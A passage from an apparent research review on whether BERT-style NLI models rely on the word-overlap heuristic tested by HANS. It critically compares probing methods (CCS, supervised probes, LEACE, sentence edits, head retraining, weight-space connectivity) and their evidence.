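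1. Turn each example into a question and answer it both ways. For the lawyer and the actor, one version asks whether it follows that the actor saw the lawyer and ends in "yes", and the other ends in "no".
2. Run both versions through the frozen model and keep a vector for each.
3. Subtract the average "yes" vector from every "yes" vector, and the average "no" vector from every "no" vector. Otherwise, the easiest difference to find would be the final word.
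4. Train a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no", by minimising

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
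| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The prediction for a new question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first row. Training does not determine whether a high value means "yes" or "no", so Burns and colleagues tried both interpretations and kept the more accurate. The reported accuracy can therefore never fall below 0.5, and on 1,000 test questions a probe that guessed at random would average about 0.51.

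Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option was equally common, averaged 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels averaged 83.7%.

### Training on MNLI alone or with HANS

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux fine-tuned copies of BERT-large on 25 to 16,000 non-neutral MNLI pairs. They fine-tuned another copy on 8,000 MNLI pairs and 8,000 HANS pairs from all HANS categories, matching the largest MNLI set in size. They then rewrote pairs from both datasets as questions and took the vectors for the opening [CLS] token from layer 23 of 24. Each figure for a fine-tuned model averages five runs with 2,000 examples each.

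| Fine-tuning data | Supervised probe, MNLI | Supervised probe, HANS | CCS, MNLI | CCS, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.61 | just above 0.5 | just above 0.5 |
| 25 MNLI pairs | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 100 MNLI pairs | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 MNLI pairs | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 8,000 MNLI pairs | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 16,000 MNLI pairs | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
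| 8,000 MNLI and 8,000 HANS pairs | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

The paper's main text gives slightly different HANS figures for the mixed model (0.85 for the supervised probe and 0.62 for CCS). The table uses the averages of the individual runs.

Before fine-tuning, the correct answer was no harder to read from the model for HANS examples than for MNLI examples. The same was true of DeBERTa, a newer model, which had supervised probing scores of 0.70 on HANS and 0.68 on MNLI. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that the heuristics are absent from pretrained models, which agrees with Rajaee and colleagues' earlier result for BERT.

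With 16,000 MNLI pairs, the supervised probe did 14 points worse on HANS than on MNLI. With the mixed set this gap disappeared, but CCS still did 19 points worse on HANS.

As the training data grew, the supervised HANS score fell from 0.70 to 0.58 between 1,000 and 8,000 MNLI pairs and then rose to 0.72. The researchers found the same drop when they repeated the experiment, and they could not fully explain it. The drop was smaller in layer 24. Oddly, the supervised MNLI score was also ten points higher with the mixed set than with 8,000 MNLI pairs alone, perhaps because training on the mixed set took twice as many steps.

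The five runs appear to use different samples of pairs with the same fine-tuned model. The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained on identical data differed a lot on HANS, so some of the differences between rows could come from chance differences between individual models.

### Comparison with the model's own answers

The models trained only on MNLI answered HANS at about chance level, however many pairs they had trained on. Yet for the model trained on 16,000 pairs, the supervised probe got 72% of HANS right. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that the shortcut had not completely overridden the model's knowledge of the task, and that the model failed to use the knowledge that remained. Because CCS stayed at chance, like the model's answers, they suggest that reliance on the shortcut may be even stronger than the supervised probe's scores imply.

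The mixed model complicates this interpretation because its own answers on HANS improved substantially. BERT got all of HANS right when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, so 8,000 pairs and five passes through the data could plausibly bring BERT-large close to that. A model can't answer HANS pairs correctly unless its vectors distinguish them. If the mixed model answered most of them correctly, a CCS score of 0.65 reflects the limits of CCS more than those of the model.

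Even the supervised score of 0.83 may underestimate what the mixed model had learned. The models were trained on ordinary sentence pairs, but the probes used vectors from questions with an answer attached. Some of what the mixed model had learned may not have carried over to this format.

### Does CCS detect a hidden shortcut?

The shortcut could still have survived in the mixed model, undetected by the supervised probe. A probe trained on correct labels can pick out a faint signal and ignore a stronger one that points to the wrong answer. CCS uses no labels, so it should find the stronger one.

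The third step of CCS weakens this argument. If the shortcut leads a model to represent every HANS hypothesis as entailed, the "yes" version looks true and the "no" version looks false in every pair. Subtracting the averages removes this difference because it is the same in all the pairs. If the researchers trained CCS on HANS pairs, as seems likely, CCS could not have detected the shortcut even in a model that followed it completely. A score near 0.5 would show only that the remaining variation did not match the correct labels.

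Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* by training CCS on maths solutions that were all correct. As this reasoning predicts, CCS did significantly worse than when half the solutions were wrong. But when all of them were wrong, it did at least as well as with the balanced set, which the researchers found surprising. The averages therefore evidently don't always remove everything relevant.

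A better test would be to train CCS on MNLI pairs and apply the resulting probe to HANS without recalculating the averages. If the shortcut had survived, the probe should output "yes" for nearly all of HANS.

CCS scores also depend heavily on choices unrelated to the shortcut, such as which vectors and layer are used. For the model trained on 8,000 MNLI pairs, CCS scored 0.70 on MNLI with the opening marker's vector but 0.50 with the average of all the vectors. The supervised probe still scored 0.73 with that average. For the 16,000-pair model, CCS scored 0.81 on MNLI at layer 21 but averaged 0.65 at layer 23, where its five runs ranged from 0.52 to 0.88. That average equals the mixed model's score on HANS, even though the supervised probe scored 0.86 on MNLI with the same layer 23 vectors.

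Two of these concerns apply less to the mixed model. Its five CCS scores on HANS were all between 0.60 and 0.67, so a few failed runs did not pull down the average. The researchers also report that CCS did worse on HANS than on MNLI across the model's layers, not only at layer 23. The difference is probably real, but it could have causes other than the shortcut.

### Doubts about what CCS finds

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features other than truth also satisfy the CCS training objective. For any yes/no property h of a question (1 or 0), such as whether the premise is in the passive, a probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the objective zero while ignoring the correct answer. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property or that training will find it. Which property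 training finds depends on what is prominent in the vectors.

Their experiments show that this happens in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained CCS on vectors from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Its accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to about 50%. Many of the probes identified the added word perfectly instead. Others, which differed only in their random starting weights, did not. When the prompts included the opinion of a character named Alice, CCS predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

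*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the general point that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, but the next most prominent one need not be the model's knowledge. On HANS, it might be a difference between sentence patterns, since the 30 templates differ in many visible ways, such as passives, relative clauses and words like "unless". MNLI has no templates, so CCS could do better there for this reason alone.

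CCS is unreliable on other NLI data too. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran it 30 times, each with different starting weights, on vectors from Llama-2-7B. Accuracy on SNLI averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. On RTE, another NLI dataset, it averaged 54%. Taking the SNLI vectors from the full stop after the answer, rather than the answer itself, raised the average to 85%.

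Schouten and Bloem also developed a form of CCS that needs no random start. It ranks directions in the vectors by how strongly the two versions of each question differ along them. On datasets where CCS was reliable, one direction clearly stood out. On SNLI the contrast was spread over several directions, so the question pairs had not isolated a single feature. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, the top direction seemed to correspond to whether the events were pleasant or unpleasant, and the second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

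The problem persists in more recent models. Canavan and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether political statements were factually correct. CCS and most of the other methods they tried gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

The supervised result for the mixed model therefore deserves more weight than the CCS result, but its score of 0.83 doesn't show that counterexamples taught the encoder a general rule. The model was trained on pairs from all of HANS's categories, and the probe was then trained and tested on more HANS pairs, so either could have learned to recognise sentence patterns instead.

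### A linear boundary in models trained without counterexamples

Delbari and Pilehvar tested whether the correct answers can be read from a model before any counterexample training. They fine-tuned models on MNLI, removed the classification head and kept the vector it would have received for each HANS pair. They then fitted a new linear boundary to these vectors using the correct HANS labels. As a control, they fitted the boundary again with shuffled labels. The table gives their results for BERT-base on HANS, MNLI and sections of the Stress Test.

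| Test | Original head | New linear boundary | Boundary with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4% | 82.4% | 48.0% |
| HANS | 65.0% | 95.6% | 56.2% |
| Stress Test, word overlap | 59.0% | 80.9% | 48.0% |
| Stress Test, negation | 56.0% | 80.1% | 47.9% |
| Stress Test, numerical reasoning | 42.6% | 97.4% | 51.5% |

The contrast was even larger for DistilBERT. Its head correctly classified fewer than 10% of the non-entailed HANS pairs, but a new boundary separated entailed from non-entailed pairs with 91.1% accuracy. Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the encoder encodes the relevant knowledge and that the head's boundaries are misaligned with it.

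They found that HANS became easier to separate as they increased the share of MNLI used to train BERT from 5% to 100%. They take this as a sign that separability reflects growing knowledge of the task.

### Were any templates held out?

Delbari and Pilehvar do not describe fitting the boundary on some HANS templates and testing it on others. They may not have held out any pairs at all. With two equally common classes, a boundary fitted to shuffled labels should get 50% of new pairs right. If one fits d weights to N random labels and tests on those same labels, the expected accuracy is roughly

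Φ(√(d/N))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. BERT-base's vectors have 768 numbers and HANS has 30,000 pairs, which gives Φ(0.16), or about 56.4%. This is almost exactly the 56.2% they report, so they probably fitted and tested the boundary on the same pairs.

Reusing the pairs probably inflates the 95.6% only a little, because a classifier with 768 weights can't memorise 30,000 labels. The templates are a bigger concern. All 1,000 pairs from a HANS template have the same label, so a classifier can get the label right just by recognising the template. If each template's vectors form a tight cluster, a linear boundary can almost always separate the 30 clusters by label in 768 dimensions, however the labels are assigned.

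Shuffling the labels of individual pairs doesn't control for this, since it gives each template a mixture of both labels. A stricter control, similar to Hewitt and Liang's random tags, would give all pairs from the same template the same random label. If a boundary also separated those labels with about 95% accuracy, the original result would be weak evidence that the model encodes entailment. Fitting the boundary on some constructions and testing it on others would be even more informative.

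Results on the other datasets are consistent with this concern. Separability was highest on the numerical section of the Stress Test, but a boundary could separate those examples well using the phrase cues that Liu and colleagues found, without any reasoning about numbers. On PAWS, whose sentences are more varied, a BERT model trained on Quora questions reached only 61.4% separability, compared with 57.2% for shuffled labels. The PAWS result is only loosely comparable because it comes from a paraphrase task and a different model.

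The word overlap section of the Stress Test is better evidence for a misaligned head. It consists of ordinary MNLI pairs with a phrase added to the hypothesis, so its labels don't depend on templates. The original head scored 59.0%, but a new boundary reached 80.9%, close to the 82.4% for unmodified MNLI. The added phrase seems to have preserved most of the information about the answer but moved the vectors to where the old boundaries no longer worked.

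### Why the two supervised scores differ

Both papers fitted supervised linear probes to BERT models trained only on MNLI, but one reports 95.6% on HANS and the other 72%. Their methods otherwise differ in almost every respect.

| | Delbari and Pilehvar | Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT-base | BERT-large |
| MNLI training pairs | About 392,000, three labels | 16,000, two labels |
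| Input to the probed model | Ordinary sentence pairs | Questions with "yes" or "no" added |
| Layer | Last | Second to last |
| HANS pairs for the probe | 30,000 | 2,000 per run, split into training and test |
| Test pairs | Probably the same as the training pairs | Separate |

Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, because Delbari and Pilehvar also found strong separability in BERT-large. The amount of data probably matters more. Even 5% of MNLI, the smallest share they tried, is about 20,000 pairs, more than the largest set in the other study. The smaller probe also learned from fewer than 2,000 pairs, each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers, so it could easily fit accidental patterns that didn't hold in the test pairs.

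The mixed model's supervised HANS score was 11 points higher than that of the model trained on 16,000 MNLI pairs. But a model trained on all of MNLI, with no added counterexamples, may already separate the HANS classes much better than either. A high label-probe score after counterexample training is therefore not enough to show that the training improved the encoder.

### If the fault lies in the head

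If the encoder already separates entailed from non-entailed pairs with high word overlap, counterexample training could work mainly by moving the classification head's decision boundary. The model's predictions would then improve with little change to its representations, which would fit Min and colleagues' Missed Connection Hypothesis. Retraining only the head on the counterexamples would test this directly.

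Delbari and Pilehvar also attribute the differences between training runs to the head. They compared two BERT models that scored 67.6% and 52.8% on HANS and found almost the same separability, 95.5% and 95.0%. Two runs are a small sample, and if the boundary can separate the classes by recognising templates, it would score highly on both models anyway. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* reports that good and bad runs lie in separate basins, which suggests that they may differ in more than the head.

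The encoder also contributes to the errors. In Delbari and Pilehvar's plots of the vectors, MNLI pairs form three regions, one for each label, and most HANS pairs, both entailment and non-entailment, lie in or near the entailment region. This remained true after training on their label-balanced version of MNLI. The head misclassifies non-entailment HANS pairs because the encoder puts their vectors on the entailment side of a boundary that works for MNLI.

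Correcting only the head would therefore require one set of boundaries that works for both datasets. Delbari and Pilehvar did not show that this is possible, because they fitted a separate boundary to each test set. A boundary that classifies the HANS pairs correctly might misclassify some of the ordinary entailed pairs in MNLI, and improving the head's accuracy on one dataset would then reduce it on the other.

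## Intervention experiments: does the model still use word overlap?

Probes cannot show whether word overlap affects a model's answers, so researchers change the sentences, the vectors or the weights and check whether the answers change. The clearest evidence comes from editing sentences. When Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model to lower the overlap of entailed pairs without changing the correct label, both BERT and RoBERTa became less confident in the right answer. Models trained in the ordinary way therefore seem to use overlap. No one appears to have run such an experiment on a model trained with added counterexamples.

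### Properties a model encodes without needing them

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built NLI training sets in which a particular property was the same in every sentence, so it could not help a model predict the label. For tense, they kept only the MNLI pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 for training. They did the same for singular subjects and singular objects, and trained comparison models on random MNLI samples of the same sizes.

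Probes did about equally well on both kinds of model. For one type of encoder, a probe identified tense with 82.9% accuracy when the encoder had been trained on the random sample and 82.8% when it had been trained only on past-tense pairs. Guessing would get 50%. The corresponding accuracies were 79.5% and 78.8% for the number of the subject, and 76.1% and 75.5% for the number of the object.

Much of this information came from the encoders' pretrained word vectors. With random starting vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it remained above chance and about the same for both training sets. In another experiment, the inputs were strings of the letters "a" and "b", and the label depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings, so it was unrelated to the label. A probe could still detect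 the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller encoders.

These encoders were simpler than BERT, and none of the properties was word overlap. But BERT also starts from pretraining, which already makes overlap partly decodable from its representations. A probe could therefore detect overlap in a counterexample-trained model even if overlap had no effect on the model's answers.

### Editing the sentences

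Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, uses the short programs that describe suspected shortcuts to test whether a trained model relies on them.

1. Take pairs that have both the feature and the label associated with it. For overlap, these are entailed pairs that share many words.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite each pair so that the feature disappears but the correct label stays the same, with as few changes as possible.
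3. Run the program to confirm that the feature is gone, and have a second language model, Qwen3-32B, label the new pair without seeing the intended label. If a check fails, GPT-4o tries again.
4. Give both versions to the NLI model and compute

Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

A feature counts as used if removing it lowers the probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the change is statistically significant. The table shows five of the ten features tested. The odds ratio measures how strongly a feature predicts its label in MNLI, where 1 means not at all.

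| Feature | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average Δp for BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 points |
| More than half of the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 points |
| Shared words make up over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 points |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 points |
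| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 points (not significant) |

Nine of the ten features passed the test for BERT and six passed for RoBERTa, and the same features passed in all three training runs. The three overlap features passed for both models and had the largest effects. The feature in the last row failed for both models, although it had the highest odds ratio. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. But their test used only 27 edited pairs, so it had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size they measured.

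RoBERTa did much better than BERT on HANS, but the edits lowered its confidence about as consistently. The t-statistics for the three overlap features, which reflect this consistency, were −4.84, −4.20 and −3.53 for RoBERTa and −4.84, −4.52 and −3.85 for BERT. A much higher HANS score evidently doesn't mean that a model has stopped using overlap.

The two tests can disagree because HANS keeps overlap at its maximum, while these edits lower the overlap and keep the label at "entailment". The edits could detect the hypothetical head that adds o and m, which scores perfectly on HANS. They don't test whether a model predicts "entailment" for a non-entailed pair because the words match. For those pairs, UNMASK only compares how often the model makes that mistake with and without the feature.

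### What else the edits change

Lowering overlap usually makes a pair harder. A model that correctly infers "The lawyer defended the actor" from its passive form may be less confident about "The attorney represented the performer" simply because it has learned less about the synonyms. Some of the 15-point drop could come from such gaps rather than from use of overlap. A control could make equally difficult word replacements without changing the overlap, but Ravuru and Srivastava do not report one.

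They do report a check on sentiment classification, where the features were words such as "superb" and "terrible". Removing these words while preserving the sentiment changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average, and none of the 13 features they could test passed. So rewriting text with GPT-4o doesn't always lower a model's confidence. But a film review usually contains many other signs of the reviewer's opinion, while entailment can depend on a single word.

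Some edits also changed the correct label. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and judged that five had changed it. If one in ten edited entailments became neutral, and BERT correctly lowered its entailment probability for those by 80 points, this alone would lower the average by 8 points. The actual effect is probably smaller, because the five were borderline cases, such as a change from "never" to "rarely".

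The programs can also miss a feature that remains in another form. In a published example about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o replaced "no one knows this construction style" with "this construction style is unknown" and used "cannot" in place of "neither". The program stopped detecting negation because "cannot" was not on its list, but a model could still treat "cannot" as a sign of contradiction.

GPT-4o also removed several features at once when a pair had more than one, so Δp is an upper bound on the effect of each. This affects the overlap results because a pair that meets one of the three definitions of overlap often meets the others. The results are good evidence that BERT and RoBERTa respond to something closely tied to shared words, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

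### Erasing a feature from the vectors

Researchers can avoid rewriting sentences by editing the vectors instead. One method, iterative nullspace projection, is the repeated deletion that Joshi and colleagues used on RoBERTa-large. If w is the direction a linear probe uses to predict the feature, scaled to length one, each deletion turns a vector z into

z′ = z − (w · z)w

The probe can no longer detect the feature in z′, but a new probe may find it along another direction, so the researcher repeats the procedure. In amnesic probing, if the model's accuracy on its main task falls after these deletions, the researcher concludes that the model was using the feature.

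LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes a feature from a model's vectors in a single step. If the average vector is the same for examples with and without the feature, no linear classifier can predict the feature better than by always guessing the same answer. LEACE calculates the smallest change to the vectors that makes these averages equal. A nonlinear classifier may still detect the feature.

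Both methods have trouble when the feature is correlated with the correct label, as overlap is in MNLI. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe for the feature can then also use information needed for the task. This can happen even under ideal conditions, where separate parts of the vector hold the feature and the task information, and the first part alone predicts the feature with 100% accuracy. The probe still gives some weight to the task information if that information predicts the feature for the examples closest to the probe's boundary. It does so because using the task information moves those examples further from the boundary, and standard training favors larger distances.

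The earlier two-number encoder illustrates the damage. Let o be +1 if all the words match and −1 otherwise, and let m be +1 if the sentences agree on who did what to whom and −1 otherwise. Suppose the head answers "entailment" whenever m is positive, so the model ignores overlap. A probe that computes 0.8o + 0.6m predicts overlap perfectly, because the o term always outweighs the m term. Deleting the probe's direction turns m into 0.64m − 0.48o.

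| Words match | Roles agree | m before | m after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.16 |
| Yes | No | −1 | −1.12 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 1.12 |
| No | No | −1 | −0.16 |

The head still gets all four right, but the number it reads now depends on overlap. With some noise in the vectors, entailed pairs with full overlap would be among the first it got wrong. This would lower accuracy on the entailment half of HANS and could leave accuracy on the non-entailment half unchanged.

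Kumar and colleagues also prove that later deletions cannot undo this mixing and that enough deletions can destroy all the information in the vectors. They prove a related result for training an encoder against a second classifier. That classifier can fail to distinguish an encoder that keeps the feature from one that has discarded it. The encoder that keeps the feature can also do better on the main task, so training may produce that encoder instead.

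### Tests on models that never used the feature

To check whether this happens in practice, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI to decide whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise. They chose the presence of negation words as the feature to remove. The training pairs either all contained negation words or all lacked them, so the model had no reason to use the feature, and removing it should have made no difference.

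Repeated deletion eventually reduced the model's accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the probe, but not when they were uncorrelated. With correlated data, amnesic probing would have wrongly indicated that the model relied on negation. Anyone erasing overlap should therefore train the probe on pairs in which overlap and the NLI label are independent.

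Stopping the removal early is not a reliable solution. In a synthetic task, the model had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the feature to remove was sentence length. When accuracy began to drop, changing the length changed the model's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before any deletion. Partial removal had made the model depend on sentence length, which it had previously ignored.

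These results cast further doubt on Joshi and colleagues' experiment, in which accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap dropped after about 300 deletions. Kumar and colleagues' work predates LEACE, which doesn't need repeated deletions. But LEACE has the same basic problem, because when overlap and entailment are correlated, equalising the averages also removes any information about entailment that varies with overlap.

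### Erasing shortcuts from BERT and RoBERTa

Ravuru and Srivastava applied LEACE to the features that had passed their editing test, which included overlap and negation. The table shows accuracy on the three kinds of non-entailed pair in HANS and on HANS as a whole, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 52.4% |
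| BERT after erasure | 50.2% | 35.8% | 34.3% | 57.3% |
| RoBERTa | 80.5% | 30.2% | 40.7% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa after erasure | 94.9% | 59.3% | 63.1% | 71.6% |

Accuracy rose sharply on non-entailed pairs, but on entailed pairs it fell from more than 97% to 72% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa. The overall scores imply higher accuracies on entailed pairs, about 75% and 71%, and the paper does not explain the difference. BERT also lost about 15 points on MNLI. The erasure therefore made both models answer "entailment" less often but did little to help them distinguish entailed from non-entailed pairs.

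The same pattern appeared in the worked example, where erasing overlap damaged a model that had never used it. BERT probably did use overlap, so some of its gain may come from removing the shortcut, but the HANS scores can't separate that effect from the effect of the damage.

The same paper gives a clearer example of such damage. Editing sentiment words out of film reviews had hardly affected BERT, but erasing the corresponding features from its vectors cut its accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%. The direction that encodes whether a review contains "terrible" presumably also encodes whether the reviewer disliked the film.

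### Retraining only the head

Delbari and Pilehvar argue that the classification head causes many of the errors on HANS. If they are right, retraining the head alone should help. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this with Kirichenko and colleagues' method. For each confirmed feature, they divided MNLI's training pairs into six groups, based on which of the three labels a pair had and whether it contained the feature, and took the same number of pairs from each group. They then froze the encoder and trained a new head on these pairs.

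BERT lost 3.4 points on MNLI and did not improve on HANS. With Kirichenko and colleagues' original settings, its MNLI accuracy varied from 51.5% to 79.7% between runs, and its HANS score averaged 51.3%, slightly below the ordinary model's. RoBERTa's scores hardly changed. The method can work on text, since it raised BERT's accuracy on the worst group in a dataset of toxic comments from 59.0% to 71.8%. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that NLI is harder because its shortcuts are spread over three labels and involve grammar, which a new head cannot reweight.

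*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between tasks. A head trained with the usual penalty on large weights favours directions in which the vectors vary a lot, because it can use them with small weights. Whitening removes this preference by rescaling the vectors so they vary equally in every direction. It raised accuracy on the worst group by 13.5 points in a task with birds and backgrounds, but made no significant difference for BERT on MNLI, where the shortcut was negation. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a "simple" feature in this sense and that a model may need it to judge entailment.

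Neither result refutes Delbari and Pilehvar. They fitted a new linear boundary to HANS labels, whereas Ravuru and Srivastava fitted theirs to MNLI pairs. The overlap features that defined the groups were also loose. For example, 88.5% of MNLI's entailed pairs share more than two words, so the balanced groups probably contained few non-entailed pairs in which every word matched. The encoder may contain the right information, but these pairs may do too little to train the head to use it. The experiment does show that rebalancing MNLI and retraining the head is not enough. Retraining the head on actual counterexamples would be a fairer test.

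Head retraining also exposed a weakness in the editing test. It reduced the average size of Δp for BERT by 62%, which looks like a large drop in reliance on shortcuts, even though BERT's HANS score did not improve. Product of experts reduced Δp less, by 52%, but raised the HANS score from 52.4% to 63.8%.

One possible reason is that Δp depends on how confident a model is. Suppose an edit lowers the log-odds of entailment from 1 to 0, and so the probability from 73% to 50%. If a new head halves all the log-odds, the same edit lowers the probability only from 62% to 50%. Δp shrinks by almost half, though the model's answers are the same. Researchers could avoid this by also reporting how often an edit changes the answer, as Zhang and colleagues did with their image patch.

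### The angle between the label and the shortcut

A shortcut might be easy to read from a model and still do little harm if the model stores it separately from the information it uses to answer. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tries to measure this separation. He trains one linear probe to predict the correct label and another to predict the shortcut, and compares their directions:

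entanglement = |w_label · w_shortcut| / (‖w_label‖ × ‖w_shortcut‖)

This is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line.

Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on data in which a shortcut predicted the label for up to 99% of examples. Two of the three shortcuts were added artificially to sentiment data. One put negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case, and the other began positive reviews with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third was word overlap in MNLI, where pairs counted as high-overlap if they were above the median and low-overlap otherwise.

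Probes could read the speaker labels almost perfectly, but the labels did less harm than capitals. When Singh trained Gemma with 99% of examples following the shortcut, its accuracy on reviews without the shortcut was 84.2% for speaker labels and 60.2% for capitals. A model trained without capitals scored 91.8%. In the later experiments on reducing the shortcuts, the angle at the end of ordinary training was about 90° for speaker labels in both models. For capitals, it was about 74° in Llama and 77° in Gemma. This fits the idea that the harm depends on how a model stores a shortcut, and not only on whether a probe can read it.

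The evidence for word overlap is weaker. In the training plots, entanglement in the deeper layers is roughly 0.10 to 0.15 for overlap in Llama and 0.06 to 0.11 in Gemma. The range is about the same for speaker labels, so the measure would not distinguish overlap from this supposedly harmless shortcut. The measure also depends on probes. Kumar and colleagues' proof implies that when a shortcut is correlated with the label, the shortcut probe's direction can shift towards the label's, which would change the angle between them even if the model stayed the same.

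Singh then added a training penalty for alignment between the two directions. The table shows accuracy on data where the shortcut does not help, after training on a set in which 99% of examples followed it.

| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary training | With the penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | +10.0 |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | +10.0 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | +10.0 |
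| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | +10.0 |
| Speaker labels | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | −0.2 |
| Speaker labels | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | −0.2 |

All four gains are exactly 10.0 points, across two models and two unrelated tasks. Gains from separate training runs would normally vary, and the paper does not comment on the coincidence. The main results come from one random seed. The appendix describes plots of three further seeds as additional runs. However, the plots are titled "Illustrative seed-variation envelopes" and label the extra curves "illustrative seed variants", so it is unclear whether they show measured results. Until someone replicates the experiment, the reported gains are weak evidence that the penalty reduces use of overlap.

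### Separate regions of weight space

The weights themselves may also reveal whether two models follow different rules. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied the BERT models that McCoy, Min and Linzen had fine-tuned on MNLI with different random seeds. They mixed the weights of two models, θ_A and θ_B, in varying proportions:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

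They then measured the loss of each mixture on MNLI. If both models have a loss of 0.5 and the halfway mixture has a loss of 0.8, a barrier of 0.3 separates them. If the loss never rises between the two models, they lie in the same basin.

Juneja and colleagues compared the five best and five worst models on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. The loss tended to rise between a good model and a bad one, but there was no such barrier between two good models or two bad ones. They used the barriers between all the models to sort them into two groups. A model's position relative to these groups predicted its accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs much better than sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises around the model's minimum. They needed only MNLI data to find the groups, so the method could in principle detect a shortcut without a challenge set.

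Neither basin was free of shortcuts, however. Models that did well on constituent pairs tended to be in the basin that did badly on lexical overlap, while models in the other basin tended to follow the constituent heuristic. Models in this other basin had apparently learned enough grammar to reject a hypothesis that swaps the subject and object, but they relied on a shortcut that itself requires grammar. This resembles the switch from one shortcut to another in the planted-shortcut experiments.

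Models also seem to get stuck in these basins. In a related experiment on paraphrases, models near the edge of the shortcut-following group sometimes moved to the other group with further training, but those near its centre became more firmly part of it. Training longer on the same data may therefore help only some models.

Training on counterexamples might move a model into a different basin or only change its behaviour within the old one. Juneja and colleagues trained all their models on the same data, so we can't tell which from their results. One could test this by mixing the weights of an ordinary model with those of a model trained on subject-object swaps and looking for a barrier. A barrier would suggest that the two models follow different rules. Finding no barrier would be harder to interpret, because a small change to the head alone could alter many answers while the model stays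 in the same basin.

### Tests on counterexample-trained models

None of these papers tested an NLI model trained on newly made counterexamples. Ravuru and Srivastava come closest, because in one version of their rebalancing they fine-tuned all of BERT instead of only the head. Balancing the groups gave more weight to MNLI's own high-overlap non-entailed pairs and to its low-overlap entailed pairs, which template-made data usually lack.

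After this training, the average size of Δp fell by 62%. This average covers all the confirmed features, including negation, and Ravuru and Srivastava do not give a separate figure for overlap. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs rose from 9.5% to 27.2%, though it varied widely between runs. Its overall HANS score rose from 52.4% to 56.8%, and RoBERTa's rose from 74.5% to 76.7%. Training on natural counterexamples may therefore have reduced BERT's use of shortcuts without eliminating it, but a drop in confidence could explain part of the change in Δp, as it could for the retrained head.

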